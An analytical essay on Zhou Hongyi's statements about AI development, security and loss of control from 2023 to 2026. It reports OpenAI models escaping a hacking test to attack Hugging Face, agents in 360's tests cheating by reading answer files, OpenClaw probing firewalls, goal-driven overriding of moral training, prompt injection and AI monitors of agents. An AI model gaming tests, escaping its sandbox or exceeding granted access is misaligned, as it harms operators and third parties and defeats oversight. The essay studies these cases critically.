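# Zhou Hongyi on AI safety and development: "not developing is the greatest insecurity"

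## What did Zhou Hongyi say, and is it the official Chinese position?

Zhou Hongyi is a Chinese entrepreneur who founded 360, a cybersecurity company that also builds and sells artificial intelligence (AI). He warns that AI systems will escape human control, but he also urges China to keep developing them. Both ideas already appear in a short post he published on 30 March 2023 in response to an open letter asking AI laboratories to halt their most advanced work for six months. Zhou wrote that the greatest risk to security is a lack of development, a view summarized by the slogan "not developing is the greatest insecurity."

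Chinese officials who speak about AI tend to use a different formula from Zhou's, calling for development and security together without putting either first. Readers abroad could easily take his statement for government policy because state-run newspapers printed it and he sits on a national advisory body.

Zhou belongs to the National Committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body, as Global Times noted in *Chinese firms can narrow AI gap with US* (2024). The CPPCC does not make law. Its members submit proposals, and other bodies decide what to do with them. Before the March 2024 session, Zhou said he would propose that the country regulate AI security, according to press coverage that 360 reposted in *《中国日报》等刊发全国政协委员周鸿祎两会采访*. Later that year, the World Internet Conference elected him a chair of its first AI committee. Ren and Yang (2024) report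 in *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路* that he was the only entrepreneur among the chairs. These posts give him access and some standing, but they do not make him a government spokesman.

He also earns money when firms adopt AI and when they worry about it. His company, 360, offers a large model (the usual Chinese term for a large AI system such as those behind chatbots) and an assistant for office work, and it sells protection against cyberattacks. In June 2026 it launched an AI system that looks for flaws in software and another that runs a network's defences. Zhou introduced them with a speech saying that the security industry's old remedies had stopped working. Caijing's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026) carries a notice that the text is company publicity. His claims may still be true, but much of the evidence for what he thinks comes from product launches.

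The meaning of the disputed sentence also depends on the word *anquan* (安全), which can mean either safety or security. English-language writers on AI usually separate safety, meaning that a system does no harm, from security, meaning protection against attackers or rival states. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*) uses *anquan* in three ways within a few paragraphs. *Anquan* is a property of the technology, next to reliability and controllability, a condition of society that AI development has to protect, and the subject of a doctrine about relations between countries.

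So a Chinese reader could find two claims in Zhou's sentence. One is that a country without strong AI is vulnerable to countries that have it. The other is that halting work on AI would leave people less safe from AI itself, perhaps because nobody can defend against a technology they do not understand. The open letter was mainly about the dangers of the technology, which a reply about national strength would not address.

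### The Weibo post of 30 March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, an organisation that studies technological risks to humanity, published the letter. It asked laboratories to stop training any system "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The American company OpenAI had released the GPT-4 model earlier that month. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind such models. The signatories asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and untruth, and whether they should build nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace humans.

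Zhou did not support the pause, although some researchers in China did, as the South China Morning Post reported in *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. Three English-language newspapers covered his reply on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. They reported different parts of it, and none printed his original Chinese wording.

Zhou's central claim, as paraphrased in the state-run China Daily (Liu, 2023, *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*), was that not developing AI models would be the biggest risk to security, because the models will bring a new industrial revolution and raise productivity, making countries more competitive. The Global Times, also state-run, quoted him directly in *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023). After mentioning that he works in the security business himself,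 Zhou said that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development".

The two versions differ in scope. Liu's paraphrase is about one industry, and the danger it describes is failing to develop "these models". In the quotation, "development" has no object and could cover the economy or technology at large, which makes the line read as a maxim about how nations stay secure. Without the Chinese text, it is unclear which version is closer to what Zhou said.

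Zhou's reasons matter more than the scope, and both newspapers report economic ones. In Global Times, he argues that GPT (OpenAI's series of models, which he uses as a name for the whole technology) matters more than the invention of the internet, and that it will dramatically increase productivity and therefore national competitiveness, "so China must catch up". Neither newspaper reports him as arguing that a pause would make AI systems behave worse. On this evidence, his sentence is mostly about the position of countries, and it covers the safety of AI systems only because *anquan* is a broad word.

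Zhou made two other claims in the post that bear directly on the pause. He wrote that Chinese companies were about two years behind GPT-4, so it was too early to worry about the risks. He also wrote that the evolution of AI no longer obeyed any individual's will, and that something beyond human imagination had happened on GPT's evolutionary path. The second claim is odd next to the first, because it might seem a reason to worry sooner if nobody is steering the technology. Zhou seems to have meant it as a remark about the letter, that no group of signatories, however famous, could stop what was under way.

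The third report, Jiang's *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI* in the South China Morning Post, has a different tone. It quotes a forecast that the two state-run newspapers left out. Zhou expected GPT-6 to GPT-8 to "develop consciousness" and even to evolve into a new species. He also wrote that "no one has a definitive answer" on how humans should deal with the security challenges that AI brings.

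In the same post, China Daily's readers saw Zhou dismiss Musk's concerns, while Jiang's readers saw him predict a new species within a few product generations. Even in March 2023, Zhou was less relaxed about AI than the sentence about development suggests on its own.

Zhou had made most of the post's points five days earlier at the China Development Forum, a conference in Beijing hosted by a research centre of the State Council (China's cabinet). According to China Banking News (2023), he said there that GPT was a new industrial revolution, that China trailed GPT-4 by two to three years, and that no insurmountable technical barrier prevented it from catching up. He also made the forecast about GPT-6 to GPT-8 and warned that large models might come to upgrade themselves, after which humans would face "unpredictable security challenges". The report of the speech does not include the line about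 a lack of development being the greatest risk to security. Zhou may have added it in response to the letter.

### The two-year gap and the conscious machine

The letter called for a pause only on systems stronger than GPT-4. If Chinese companies were two years from reaching GPT-4, as the post's estimate of a two-year gap suggests, the pause would not have restricted them. A six-month pause might even have helped them close about a quarter of the gap, if they had kept working at the leaders' old pace while the leaders stood still. Zhou saw at least part of this. Jiang reported that he told his followers a moratorium would not hinder China from building its own models. His objection therefore cannot have been that a pause would hold China back, and must rest on either the broader idea that development should not stop or the belief that a pause was impossible.

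The gap was plausible, at least for 360. In 2023 the company showed a prototype chatbot that often gave wrong answers, according to Yicai Global (2023). For example, it gave Lionel Messi's goal total for Argentina as 100 instead of 102. The company's shares still rose by the daily limit of 10 percent at one point the next day, before closing up 2.4 percent. Global Times lists 360 among the Chinese companies that had already shown such work when Zhou wrote his post, so he was commenting on a field his own company had just entered.

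Soon afterwards, when 360 opened its model, Smart Brain, to public testing, Zhou said he wanted to "take back" the statement about two years. He said Chinese models had caught up with GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, in many respects and were closing on GPT-4 far faster than he had expected, as Li reported in *360 releases Smart Brain*. He was promoting a product when he made these claims, and in February 2024 he was again more cautious. He told Global Times that a general Chinese model better than GPT-4 might be hard to build for now, though Chinese companies could surpass it in particular fields. By October 2026, in an interview with the technology outlet TMTPost published as *周鸿祎谈AI*, he placed Chinese models at least on the threshold of the world's first tier and named computing power as the bottleneck.

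The 2023 argument that it was "too early to worry" held only while Chinese companies were far from the frontier. By Zhou's own account they no longer are, and he no longer says it is too early. In the same interview, he calls loss of control a certainty.

OpenAI's GPT-6 models are now public, but nobody has established that they are conscious, and no agreed test could settle the question for them or for a future GPT-8. Zhou himself no longer relies on the forecast about consciousness. He told TMTPost that it is simply wrong to believe a machine without consciousness will not hurt people, because a strong goal is enough for it to do so.

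Zhou still uses the word "species", but he has changed what he means by it. In 2023, a new species was what GPT might become once it became conscious. By July 2026, according to Eastmoney's *周鸿祎出席WAIC 2026* (2026), he was applying the term to agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools, because they act on their own and do more than answer questions. By that definition, the new species already exists, whether or not it is conscious.

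### What Chinese officials say

Much of what surrounds Zhou's sentence is ordinary official opinion, including his view that AI would decide a good deal about China's economic future. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology who led China's delegation to the Bletchley AI summit in Britain, suggested in a speech in the summer of 2023 that ChatGPT would usher in a "new industrial revolution". The Washington think tank CSIS has a report of the speech, titled *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*. In March 2024 Wu told the China Development Forum, where Zhou had spoken the year before, that the government had always treated the merging of AI with the economy as an important goal, according to the China Development Research Foundation's *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024).

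*国家信息化发展报告（2023年）* (2024), an official survey of the field, opens with Xi Jinping's much-repeated line that without informatization (the spread of digital technology through the economy and government) there is no modernization. That line makes technology a condition of becoming modern, which is different from Zhou's claim that not developing is the greatest insecurity.

Officials who mention both development and safety usually present them as joint goals. A month before Zhou's post, the science ministry promised strong support for AI as a strategic industry. The minister, Wang Zhigang, described the problem with ChatGPT as how to handle it ethically and how to promote development while bearing in mind that scientific achievements can do both good and harm. Global Times printed his remark at the end of the article that included Zhou's sentence, but did not comment on the difference between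 the two statements.

The Global AI Governance Initiative made the pairing a principle later in 2023, under which states should uphold *fazhan he anquan bingzhong* (发展和安全并重), or equal weight for development and security. In another passage, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the common well-being of humanity as the aim of AI development, and the protection of society's security and respect for human rights and interests as its precondition. If that passage ranks the two, it puts security above development, because a precondition has to be met first.

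The same pattern recurs in 2025. Li Mingzheng, vice-minister of justice, told a meeting in Wuzhen in November that development and security must advance in a coordinated way, and officials there called for legal "red lines" for AI, according to China Daily (2025). At that year's Internet Security Conference, Luo Laijun, vice-chairman of the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, a national business federation, called innovation the primary driver and security the "nonnegotiable baseline" (Ma, 2025, *AI roadmap key to staving off challenges*). Zhou presented his new products at the same conference series in 2026. The Chinese summary of *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (2025), an article by the Fudan University researcher Xu Yao, also describes China's approach as based on giving development and security equal weight.

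One official statement comes closer to Zhou's view. *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (Li, 2025) reports that at the same gathering in Wuzhen, Wu Dong, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, announced that the country would continue to prioritize AI development in its plan for 2026 to 2030. The announcement is significant because it came from a regulator. But giving AI priority in an economic plan means ranking it against other uses of money and effort. Wu could promise that and still believe that some AI systems should be delayed until they are safe.

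State media have also published the opposite view to Zhou's. In February 2026, China Daily ran *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". In it, a commentator for People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, interviews Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, on why safety should be the top priority. According to an editor's note, the views are not necessarily China Daily's. Similarly, China Daily's coverage of Zhou's 2023 post does not make his opinion official policy.

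None of these official statements contains the claim that a lack of development is the greatest risk to security, but they are a small sample. Chinese leaders were talking about development and security long before large models existed, and a speech or document on another subject, from before or after Zhou's post, may well contain his sentence or something close to it. It is safer to conclude only that the formula officials repeat about AI pairs development with security, and that Zhou's sentence does not quote it.

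The difference is substantive, because giving the two goals equal weight implies that they can conflict and leaves open what to do when they do. Suppose a company has trained a model that finds flaws in banking software by itself. An official who follows the paired formula could hold the model back, release it to a few banks or allow it to go on sale, and defend any of these choices as balance. That is convenient for a government that wants to tighten and loosen control without changing its slogans, but it also means that outsiders can predict very little from the formula, including whether China would join a pause.

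Zhou's claim leaves less open to debate. It treats a lack of development as the greatest danger to security, so anyone who accepts it cannot oppose development as a whole on security grounds. Every argument for slowing down has to start from a smaller risk. The word "greatest" leaves room for other risks, and Zhou named some in the same post, but they could hardly justify more than guarding against particular harms while development continues.

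Three years later, the press was using the official formula in headlines about Zhou himself. In July 2026 he attended the World AI Conference as a representative of the security industry, and Eastmoney's headline was about promoting equal weight for AI development and security. The Securities Times, a newspaper under People's Daily, used the same headline for *周鸿祎出席WAIC 2026* (2026). Consistent with that formula, Zhou reportedly said that AI must always keep to a safe, trustworthy, reliable and controllable direction.

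## What dangers does Zhou warn about?

Zhou was warning about AI before chatbots became popular, but the dangers he describes have changed a lot since then. In 2019 he spoke vaguely of ethics. In 2024 he mostly described criminals and hostile states using AI as a weapon. By October 2026 he was saying that AI agents will inevitably get out of control while doing the jobs people give them.

### Warnings from 2019 to 2025

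Zhou's warning at the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin on 16 May 2019 was brief and general. China Daily's *Quotable quotes from business leaders at 3rd WIC* (2019) quotes three sentences from him. In one, he says that AI is developing rapidly and that people must pay attention to "the safety, ethics and morality behind it". He names no particular way in which AI might do harm. In the other two, he says his company had brought in hackers to attack many systems as a test, because it is better to find problems in-house than in the real environment.

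After the 2023 forecast of conscious machines, Zhou turned to nearer dangers. In the China Daily article about his March 2024 CPPCC proposal, which 360 reposted, he says that the technology, content and ethics of AI all pose significant dangers. His examples are deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people) made for fraud, and AI used as a weapon against a country's political and national security systems. In both cases, people use AI to do the harm. He proposed that China draft security standards for large models and evaluate the models to prevent their misuse or exploitation.

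The same repost includes a China News Service item that gives another reason for acting early. It reports that China should take the security of large models seriously to avoid restrictions in future international competition. The item does not explain what restrictions Zhou had in mind, but it treats AI security as a matter of China's international position, much as his 2023 post treated development.

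In an interview that China Daily published in August 2024, Zhou warned about risks inherent in AI models and about criminals who use AI to write attack software and build phishing websites. The newspaper illustrated misuse with a Hong Kong fraud from that February, in which criminals used deepfakes to impersonate a company's chief financial officer in a video conference and an employee transferred HK$200 million. The newspaper gave no comparable example of a model failing on its own. On the day of the interview, Zhou also announced that customers who bought 360's standard products would get its security model free.

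Gu (2025), in *2025上合组织论坛*, reports that Zhou linked flaws in AI models to physical damage in a May 2025 speech. He was addressing a Tianjin forum on AI cooperation between China and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a group of mostly Asian states. Zhou said that large models hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as fact, and that attackers can take them over through prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the text a model reads. Companies were now building agents on top of these models and giving them tools. If the model hallucinated or an attacker manipulated it, Zhou said, the agent might send an important email by mistake or halt a production line.

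This was a change from 2024, because a hallucinating agent can stop a factory even when no criminal is involved. Yet Zhou did not sound very alarmed. In the same speech he defended hallucination as a source of creativity, useful for designing drug molecules and predicting protein structures. He asked regulators to tolerate some ordinary mistakes by companies when they result from how the technology works.

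### The summer of 2026

By the spring of 2026, Zhou was talking mainly about AI agents. Many Chinese users had taken up OpenClaw, an agent program they call "the lobster". In April, Zhou warned an industry meeting that such agents carried security risks, according to the Securities Times. At the World AI Conference in July, he named misuse and loss of control as the risks to avoid.

Zhou repeated his best-known claim in the same July 2026 remarks as his warning about loss of control. Cover News's *周鸿祎亮相WAIC 2026* (2026) quotes it in Chinese: *bu fazhan cai shi zui da de bu anquan* (不发展才是最大的不安全), or "not developing is the greatest insecurity". He applied it to the AI industry, for which he said development always comes first. He again gave an economic reason, that AI had to enter industry and serve the real economy to keep producing benefits.

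Four days after the conference opened on 17 July, OpenAI disclosed an incident that gave Zhou a much better example than any he had used before. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models instead hacked the infrastructure around the test, escaped from it and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The breach was serious, though its immediate consequences were limited, and observers told Booth that it was the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared.

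Zhou's comments were in the press by 23 July, when TechWeb published *周鸿祎谈OpenAI模型自主攻击Hugging Face事件真正可怕的地方* (2026). A few days later, Sina's *周鸿祎解读Open AI智能体逃逸* (2026) reported that he considered the incident a watershed for AI safety. He saw it as a goal-driven loss of control, in which the AI acted without malice but in ways nobody could predict, and he rejected the popular idea that it had woken up and rebelled. He expected more such incidents if the industry kept loosening safety constraints while rapidly developing the technology.

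The Sina article also praises 360's products at length and reads like company publicity. It still helps to date Zhou's views, because the reports of his earlier warnings don't mention goals. He may have held the idea before July, but he made it central to his case only after OpenAI's disclosure. In September the website of Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, carried a video programme with Zhou as its guest, *智能体时代，如何保障安全* (2026). Its introduction mentions people who saw the incident as an awakening and others who thought OpenAI had staged it.

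### The mouse, the tiger and four facts

Zhou gave his fullest account in an October 2026 interview with TMTPost co-founder Liu Xiangming, who has known him for nearly thirty years. He said that loss of control is certain and the only question is how much harm it does. He compared it to losing control of an animal. With a pet mouse, the owner at worst loses the mouse, but with a tiger or a Tibetan mastiff, the owner is in danger.

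The comparison helpfully separates the chance that an AI system escapes control from the damage it can do afterwards. Zhou then sets out four facts about AI. In the interview, these mostly concern damage. They are reasons to think that AI has grown from a mouse into something more like a tiger. TMTPost's introduction instead presents them as his grounds for calling loss of control certain. Zhou says he cannot claim that the four facts together amount to harm, only that AI now has great destructive power.

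Zhou first points out that agents can act. He describes a large model as a brain and says an agent adds hands and feet. When a model without an agent goes wrong, it says something false or invents data for an essay, which people can tolerate. But an agent can press buttons, run a production line, and connect to the software of companies, governments, factories and cities.

Zhou says AI can also find vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers exploit, faster than people can, and that it finds ones they miss. His example is Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. He calls this ability a turning point because even the best hacker has to find a way in first, as a burglar has to find an unlocked back door. Once an AI agent has found a flaw, it can fairly easily write the code to exploit it, because it already knows how to program.

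Zhou also warns that developers can copy hacking skill. He says 360 has caught about 60 hacking groups with links to foreign states, and that people are now distilling hackers' experience into agents. A human hacker who scores 100 out of 100 is rare and gets tired, while an agent that scores 80 can be copied a thousand times and run without rest. These scores are illustrative and don't come from a test, but the point about copying doesn't depend on them, because a skill that took one person years to learn is easy to reproduce once it is in software. Zhou goes further and says humans will be unable to resist such automated attacks.

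The last of the four dangers, self-improvement, is still largely hypothetical. In what AI researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. Zhou raised the possibility in 2023 and now compares it to a virus that evolves each time people produce a new drug. He says AI might evolve in a good direction or a bad one, but it would improve faster than humans could understand or control. He also concedes that no mature method exists, and he relies on what OpenAI and Anthropic say about progress in their own laboratories.

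The incident at Hugging Face supports the claims about action and hacking fairly well, because OpenAI's models broke into a real company's systems without anyone directing the attack. It is weaker evidence for the claim about a thousand tireless copies, and no evidence either way on whether AI systems can improve themselves beyond human understanding.

### How control fails

Zhou describes three ways powerful AI could go wrong: misuse, random error and the pursuit of a goal.

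Misuse means that a bad person uses a capable AI to attack someone. Zhou says this is not the AI's fault, and that people can isolate the risk. Random error is the hallucination he discussed in 2025. A large model computes with probabilities, so it sometimes produces unexpected ideas. He thinks people can partly judge when this is happening.

The pursuit of a goal worries him most, and he considers it the likeliest route. His argument goes like this:

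1. Developers train large models with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model when it achieves a result.
2. An agent needs a goal, because otherwise it would be no use to anyone.
3. With a goal comes something like a will to complete the task. When the goal is strong enough, the moral training that developers added stops working.
4. A long task has many steps. If an agent has to do ten things, one of them may conflict with human interests, and the agent will do it anyway because it treats the step as justified.

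Zhou compares the moral training to the political education classes that Chinese students take. He compares its failure to a disaster film in which the power and water go off and respectable people are looting supermarkets within a week. He says all of today's models tend to use any means to reach their goals.

This argument does not require a machine to be conscious or to hate anyone. Zhou retells an American story about an AI whose task is to make ballpoint pens. When its resources run out, it concludes that humans are competing for them and sets about eliminating humans. An AI that had to solve global warming might likewise treat humanity as one more variable. These stories show only that the idea is coherent. Zhou also mentions a report he had read the day before about a "pain vector". According to the report, a model may suddenly drop its constraints if people berate it until it is in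 extreme distress. That would be a different cause of failure from a strong goal, and Zhou does not connect the two.

Zhou's own evidence comes from 360's safety tests, in which he says an agent that found answers in another directory on the hard disk would always go for them first and cheat. He likens this to the human habit of saving effort. The tests are unpublished, and Zhou does not tell Liu which models 360 used, how often it ran the test or whether it told the agent not to look. The instructions matter a great deal, because if nobody had forbidden the agent to open the directory, it took a shortcut, which is quite different from overriding its moral training.

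Zhou's account of OpenClaw also rests on 360's unpublished experience. He says that inside a company network the program probed the firewall and tried to manipulate databases, among other things, possibly as a means to some other end. Liu introduced this as an experiment that had nearly brought the company down, but the damage Zhou then describes is hypothetical. Zhou was explaining why 360 had rejected OpenClaw's design for its own office agent, Nano Work, so he had a commercial reason to make the alternative sound frightening.

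Zhou's diagnosis of OpenClaw weakens his larger claim a little. He blames its design, which lets it download any software and use any permission to satisfy the user, and its lack of a harness, the surrounding software that restricts what an agent may do. If a harness makes such behaviour rarer, then how often control fails depends partly on engineering choices. Zhou can reply that with enough agents at work, even a small chance of failure in each makes a failure somewhere almost certain. This claim is more modest and more plausible than saying that every model will stop at nothing.

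The OpenAI incident is better evidence than 360's tests because two companies reported it publicly. Zhou says the recent American cases all came from models trying to hit a mock target or earn a score, and finding methods that no human would have thought of. Booth's account of the test fits that description. The incident shows models carrying a task far beyond their operators' limits. It is weaker evidence that a strong goal defeated their moral training against hacking, because OpenAI had set them a hacking task.

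### What Zhou means by loss of control

Liu asked Zhou whether he was using the term "loss of control" differently from the American companies. Zhou said there was a slight difference, but it is larger than that. In most discussions of AI risk, the term means that a system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. Zhou also applies it to a chatbot's random mistakes and to an AI that does exactly what a criminal tells it to do.

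Chinese usage allows some of this. Tsinghua University's *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), a glossary of AI risk terms, found no established Chinese definition of AI loss of control. It distinguishes two senses based on the ordinary meaning of *shikong* (失控). In the first, a thing fails to operate according to rules or human wishes, and in the second, people lose the ability to manage it. A hallucinating agent fits the first sense even if its owner can switch it off at once. Misuse is harder to fit under either, because the AI is obeying its user.

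Zhou defines loss of control so broadly that "loss of control is certain" is true but not very surprising. Models already hallucinate, and criminals already misuse them. The claim becomes alarming only when it covers agents that pursue goals against human interests. Zhou does include these, calling this kind of failure philosophically unavoidable, but his evidence is weakest for this part of the claim.

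He is much less certain about the harm. In the interview he says that loss of control probably would not have very serious results today, and that its greatest danger is uncertainty. He also suspects American companies of embellishing their stories, but he thinks many of those stories could come true in two or three years if self-improvement proves really powerful and AI overtakes hackers with an IQ of 120 or 130. That timetable depends on self-improvement, and he says nobody has a mature method for it yet.

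## How does Zhou get from danger to faster development?

Zhou has defended continued development with two different arguments. In 2023 he cited economic rivalry and treated the dangers of AI as distant. By 2026 he cited the dangers themselves, arguing that AI can now attack computer systems, so a country needs AI of its own to defend them. His conclusion hardly changed, although the premise that the dangers were distant no longer held.

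### The 2023 argument

Zhou's reply to the pause letter was a short post, and he did not set out its logic step by step. It comes to something like this:

1. AI will bring a new industrial revolution, so it will decide how competitive a country is.
2. China is about two years behind GPT-4, so it is too early to worry about the risks.
3. Nobody can stop the technology, whatever the letter's signatories want.
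4. China should therefore keep developing AI, and failing to do so is the greatest risk to its security.

The second premise no longer holds, since Zhou now says Chinese models are at least close to the world's first tier. It was weak even in 2023, because a country that intends to catch up with the leaders will face the same risks once it does. In the premise's favour, Global Times reported him as saying that the potential risks of GPT-5 would not affect the models China was then building. On a narrow reading, he was saying only that the letter described a problem for other developers.

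Zhou's later remarks complicate the first premise. In November 2024 he said that general-purpose models had excited him the year before, but that he now saw they reached only an undergraduate's level (Zheng, 2024, *Chinese Firms Should Focus on Specialized AI Models, Not OpenAI's Path*). In June 2026 he described companies where everyone programs with AI and writes more code, yet the organisation as a whole works no faster. He compared this to mounting an advanced engine on a horse cart (TMTPost, 2026, *周鸿祎一小时密集输出*). If the gains depend this much on how firms reorganise, a country would lose little from a six-month halt to training the largest models, because its firms could spend the time learning to use the models they already had.

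Events since 2023 give the third premise some support. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. But Huang (2026) observes in *阿尔特曼、马斯克，同时给AI踩刹车* that no leading laboratory dares to slow down first, because being one model version ahead brings a large strategic advantage. Zhou told TMTPost in October that the Americans were pressing the accelerator while shouting for the brake.

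Yet Zhou has also described a government stopping a model almost overnight. He began a speech in June 2026 with the American order that barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic could not tell its users' nationalities apart, he said, so it shut off access for everyone. The order does not refute him, because it restricted who could use the models and did not stop anyone from training new ones. But it shows that a state can control a frontier system when it wants to. Even if nobody can stop AI and a pause would therefore fail, it does not follow that going faster is safe.

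### The speech of 24 June 2026

Zhou gave that speech at ISC.AI, a cybersecurity conference in Beijing, under a title declaring that China must have its own Mythos. Sina's *ISC.AI 2026 周鸿祎演讲全文* (2026) has a transcript. He called Anthropic's Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon." For thirty years, he said, attackers and defenders had stayed roughly in balance because vulnerabilities were hard to find, and he compared hunting for them to playing the lottery. Then Mythos took less than 24 hours to find a flaw that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, even though that operating system is known for its security.

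Zhou said Mythos had made the search for flaws a hundred times faster and that finding a valuable one now cost perhaps less than $1,000 in computing power. He gave no source for the first figure and cited only "relevant estimates" for the second. His general point does not depend on the exact figures. If finding flaws becomes cheap, many more people can attack, and defenders have hours instead of weeks to install a fix.

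Anthropic had given more than 40 organisations access to Mythos through an alliance called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their defences. Shen (2026) reports in *Mutually assured disruption?* that Zhou called this "astute" and complained that China was left out. He said that American organisations could scan Chinese systems with Mythos, while Chinese companies could not even look at it.

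Zhou calls this danger a second "one-way transparency". In the first, foreign hacking groups hid in Chinese networks and nobody in China could see them, a problem he says 360 spent twenty years solving. In the second, attackers run many AI hackers at once while a few Chinese experts analyse flaws by hand. According to Caijing, he said China's systems would look like a sieve to the attacker.

His newer argument therefore runs:

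1. AI can find and exploit software flaws faster and more cheaply than people can.
2. Human experts and older security products cannot keep up, so only AI can defend against AI.
3. The United States has such AI and keeps it from China.
4. Without strong AI of its own, China is exposed.
5. China must therefore build it now, without waiting for its models to catch up.

This argument is better than the one from 2023 because it addresses people's worries about AI instead of postponing them. The first and third premises are fairly solid. The second is too strong, and Zhou himself gave exceptions to it. He told the same conference that many break-ins rely on weak passwords or on tricking an employee, and that AI cannot remove a back door built into hardware. It would be more defensible to say that AI is necessary for defence against automated attacks but not sufficient for security as a whole.

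### Tulongfeng, Yitianzhen and models that govern models

Zhou also used the speech to launch two products. Tulongfeng (图龙锋) looks for software vulnerabilities, and Zhou calls it China's version of Mythos. Yitianzhen (仪天阵) detects attacks on a network and responds to them automatically. 360 offered both first to important Chinese technology suppliers and operators of critical infrastructure, in an alliance meant as a response to Glasswing.

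The evidence that Tulongfeng works comes mostly from 360's own announcements. In June the company said it had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which regulators had confirmed 105. Reuters could not verify these claims, according to AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). By 2 September, the company was claiming more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 212 confirmations in a release carried by Caijing.

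So the total roughly tripled over the summer while the confirmed number doubled, and the confirmed share fell from about 3 percent to about 2 percent. The other findings may still be valid, since official checking takes time, but outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 are real, new or serious. According to CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026), Zhou has said that Microsoft acknowledged several of the finds, including a ten-year-old flaw in Excel. That is more useful evidence than the totals. The same article reports his claim that Tulongfeng beats Mythos in some respects, and adds that such tools still have to be proven against real attacks.

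Zhou acknowledged that Anthropic's model was stronger, putting the gap in base capability at 20 to 30 percent, but said China must start anyway, "because we cannot afford to wait". To make up for the gap, his approach combines existing models with databases of known flaws, automated tools and the experience of human experts. He compared the American approach to training one genius hacker and 360's to organising a professional team.

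If that works as well as he says, it weakens the case for racing to build stronger models. A country that can match Mythos with models 20 to 30 percent weaker can defend itself with good engineering and people who understand security, even without the strongest model. Zhou could accept this, because it is close to what he recommends. But anyone who uses his argument to call for training ever larger models in China must also doubt his claims about Tulongfeng.

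Both products belong to a wider programme that Zhou calls using models to govern models (以模治模). Gu reported that in 2025 Zhou used a slightly different version of the slogan and described the approach as using a security model to solve the security problems of large models. The September release describes two lines of defence. One is meant to keep a model safe and its output reliable. The other monitors an agent for as long as it operates so that people can audit its actions, intervene and block it. Zhou told TMTPost that a company with thousands of agents needs guards for them, and that only another group of AIs can fight an AI that is out of control.

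The guards are AI systems too, and Zhou says all of today's models tend to use any means to reach their goals. He gives no reason why a guard should be an exception. His best reply to this objection would be that the guards would not work alone, because in the arrangement he describes people can also stop an agent or close the sealed environment it runs in.

360's experience with the agent program OpenClaw suggests the same. The company spent half a year trying to make a safe version and gave up because it could not predict what such an agent would do. It chose a more controllable design, put agents on separate virtual machines or in the cloud, and restricted which tools they could use. These conventional security measures would work whether or not the guard was intelligent.

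### What kind of development does Zhou want?

Zhou's practical advice has been more modest than his slogan about not developing, which suggests a race for the most powerful AI. In June 2023, three months after his post, he told a conference in Shandong that the future lay in models built for one industry, company or part of government. According to 經濟通, a Chinese-language financial news service, he said that for safety such a model should act as a "co-pilot", with human will playing the key role in every decision. He added that AI should not lead to mass layoffs.

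In 2024 he told Zheng that only giants such as Alibaba and Baidu needed to follow OpenAI in pursuing general models. He said everyone else should build specialised models, which need less computing power and might run on one or two graphics cards. One of his examples was AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the structure of proteins.

He has since become enthusiastic about agents, but the pattern is similar. At the 2026 Chongli Forum, a conference in China, he said that industry experts must put their unwritten knowledge into agents, which would then work under human direction and supervision, as Huanqiu reported in *周鸿祎剧透360将发布“短剧智能体”*. But in the same speech, he predicted that consumption of computing power might grow a billionfold in ten years.

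360 itself will not compete in base models, the large general models that others build on. Zhou told TMTPost that he had chosen to compete in agent platforms and AI security. Caijing notes that the company advertises its own base model for security work, so the promise seems to cover only general models. Zhou is urging China to keep developing AI while leaving the most expensive and perhaps most dangerous part to others. This division of labour is not inconsistent, but he still depends on advances in base models because his products improve with them.

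In 2025, Zhou asked for regulation to tolerate ordinary mistakes, but only by companies that respected a safety baseline. He modelled this request on the "safe harbour" idea from the early internet, and he also asked for uniform technical standards. His proposals would leave some room for strict rules, depending on where the baseline lay, but Gu's report does not say where Zhou would put it.

Zhou's support for open source is harder to reconcile with the rest of his argument. He told TMTPost that open source, in which developers publish their models for anyone to run and modify, is "absolutely" certain to win. He expects Chinese open models to spread from Belt and Road countries to American institutions, and later into homes, robots and cars. He also mocked Americans who compare open models to nuclear proliferation. Yet in June he had himself compared Mythos to a nuclear weapon, and said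 a Chinese Mythos must go only to authorised business customers because unrestricted release would let anyone launch cyberattacks.

He can distinguish the two cases, since an ordinary open model is not a finished hacking system. But his account of Tulongfeng weakens that distinction. If 360 could reach the level of Mythos by building a system around weaker models, a skilled criminal group might do something similar with a free downloaded model. Zhou would answer that only 360 has made the method work, thanks to its experts and data. He also says, though, that hackers' experience is now easy to copy into agents, so that advantage may not last.

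### Does the need for defence justify going faster?

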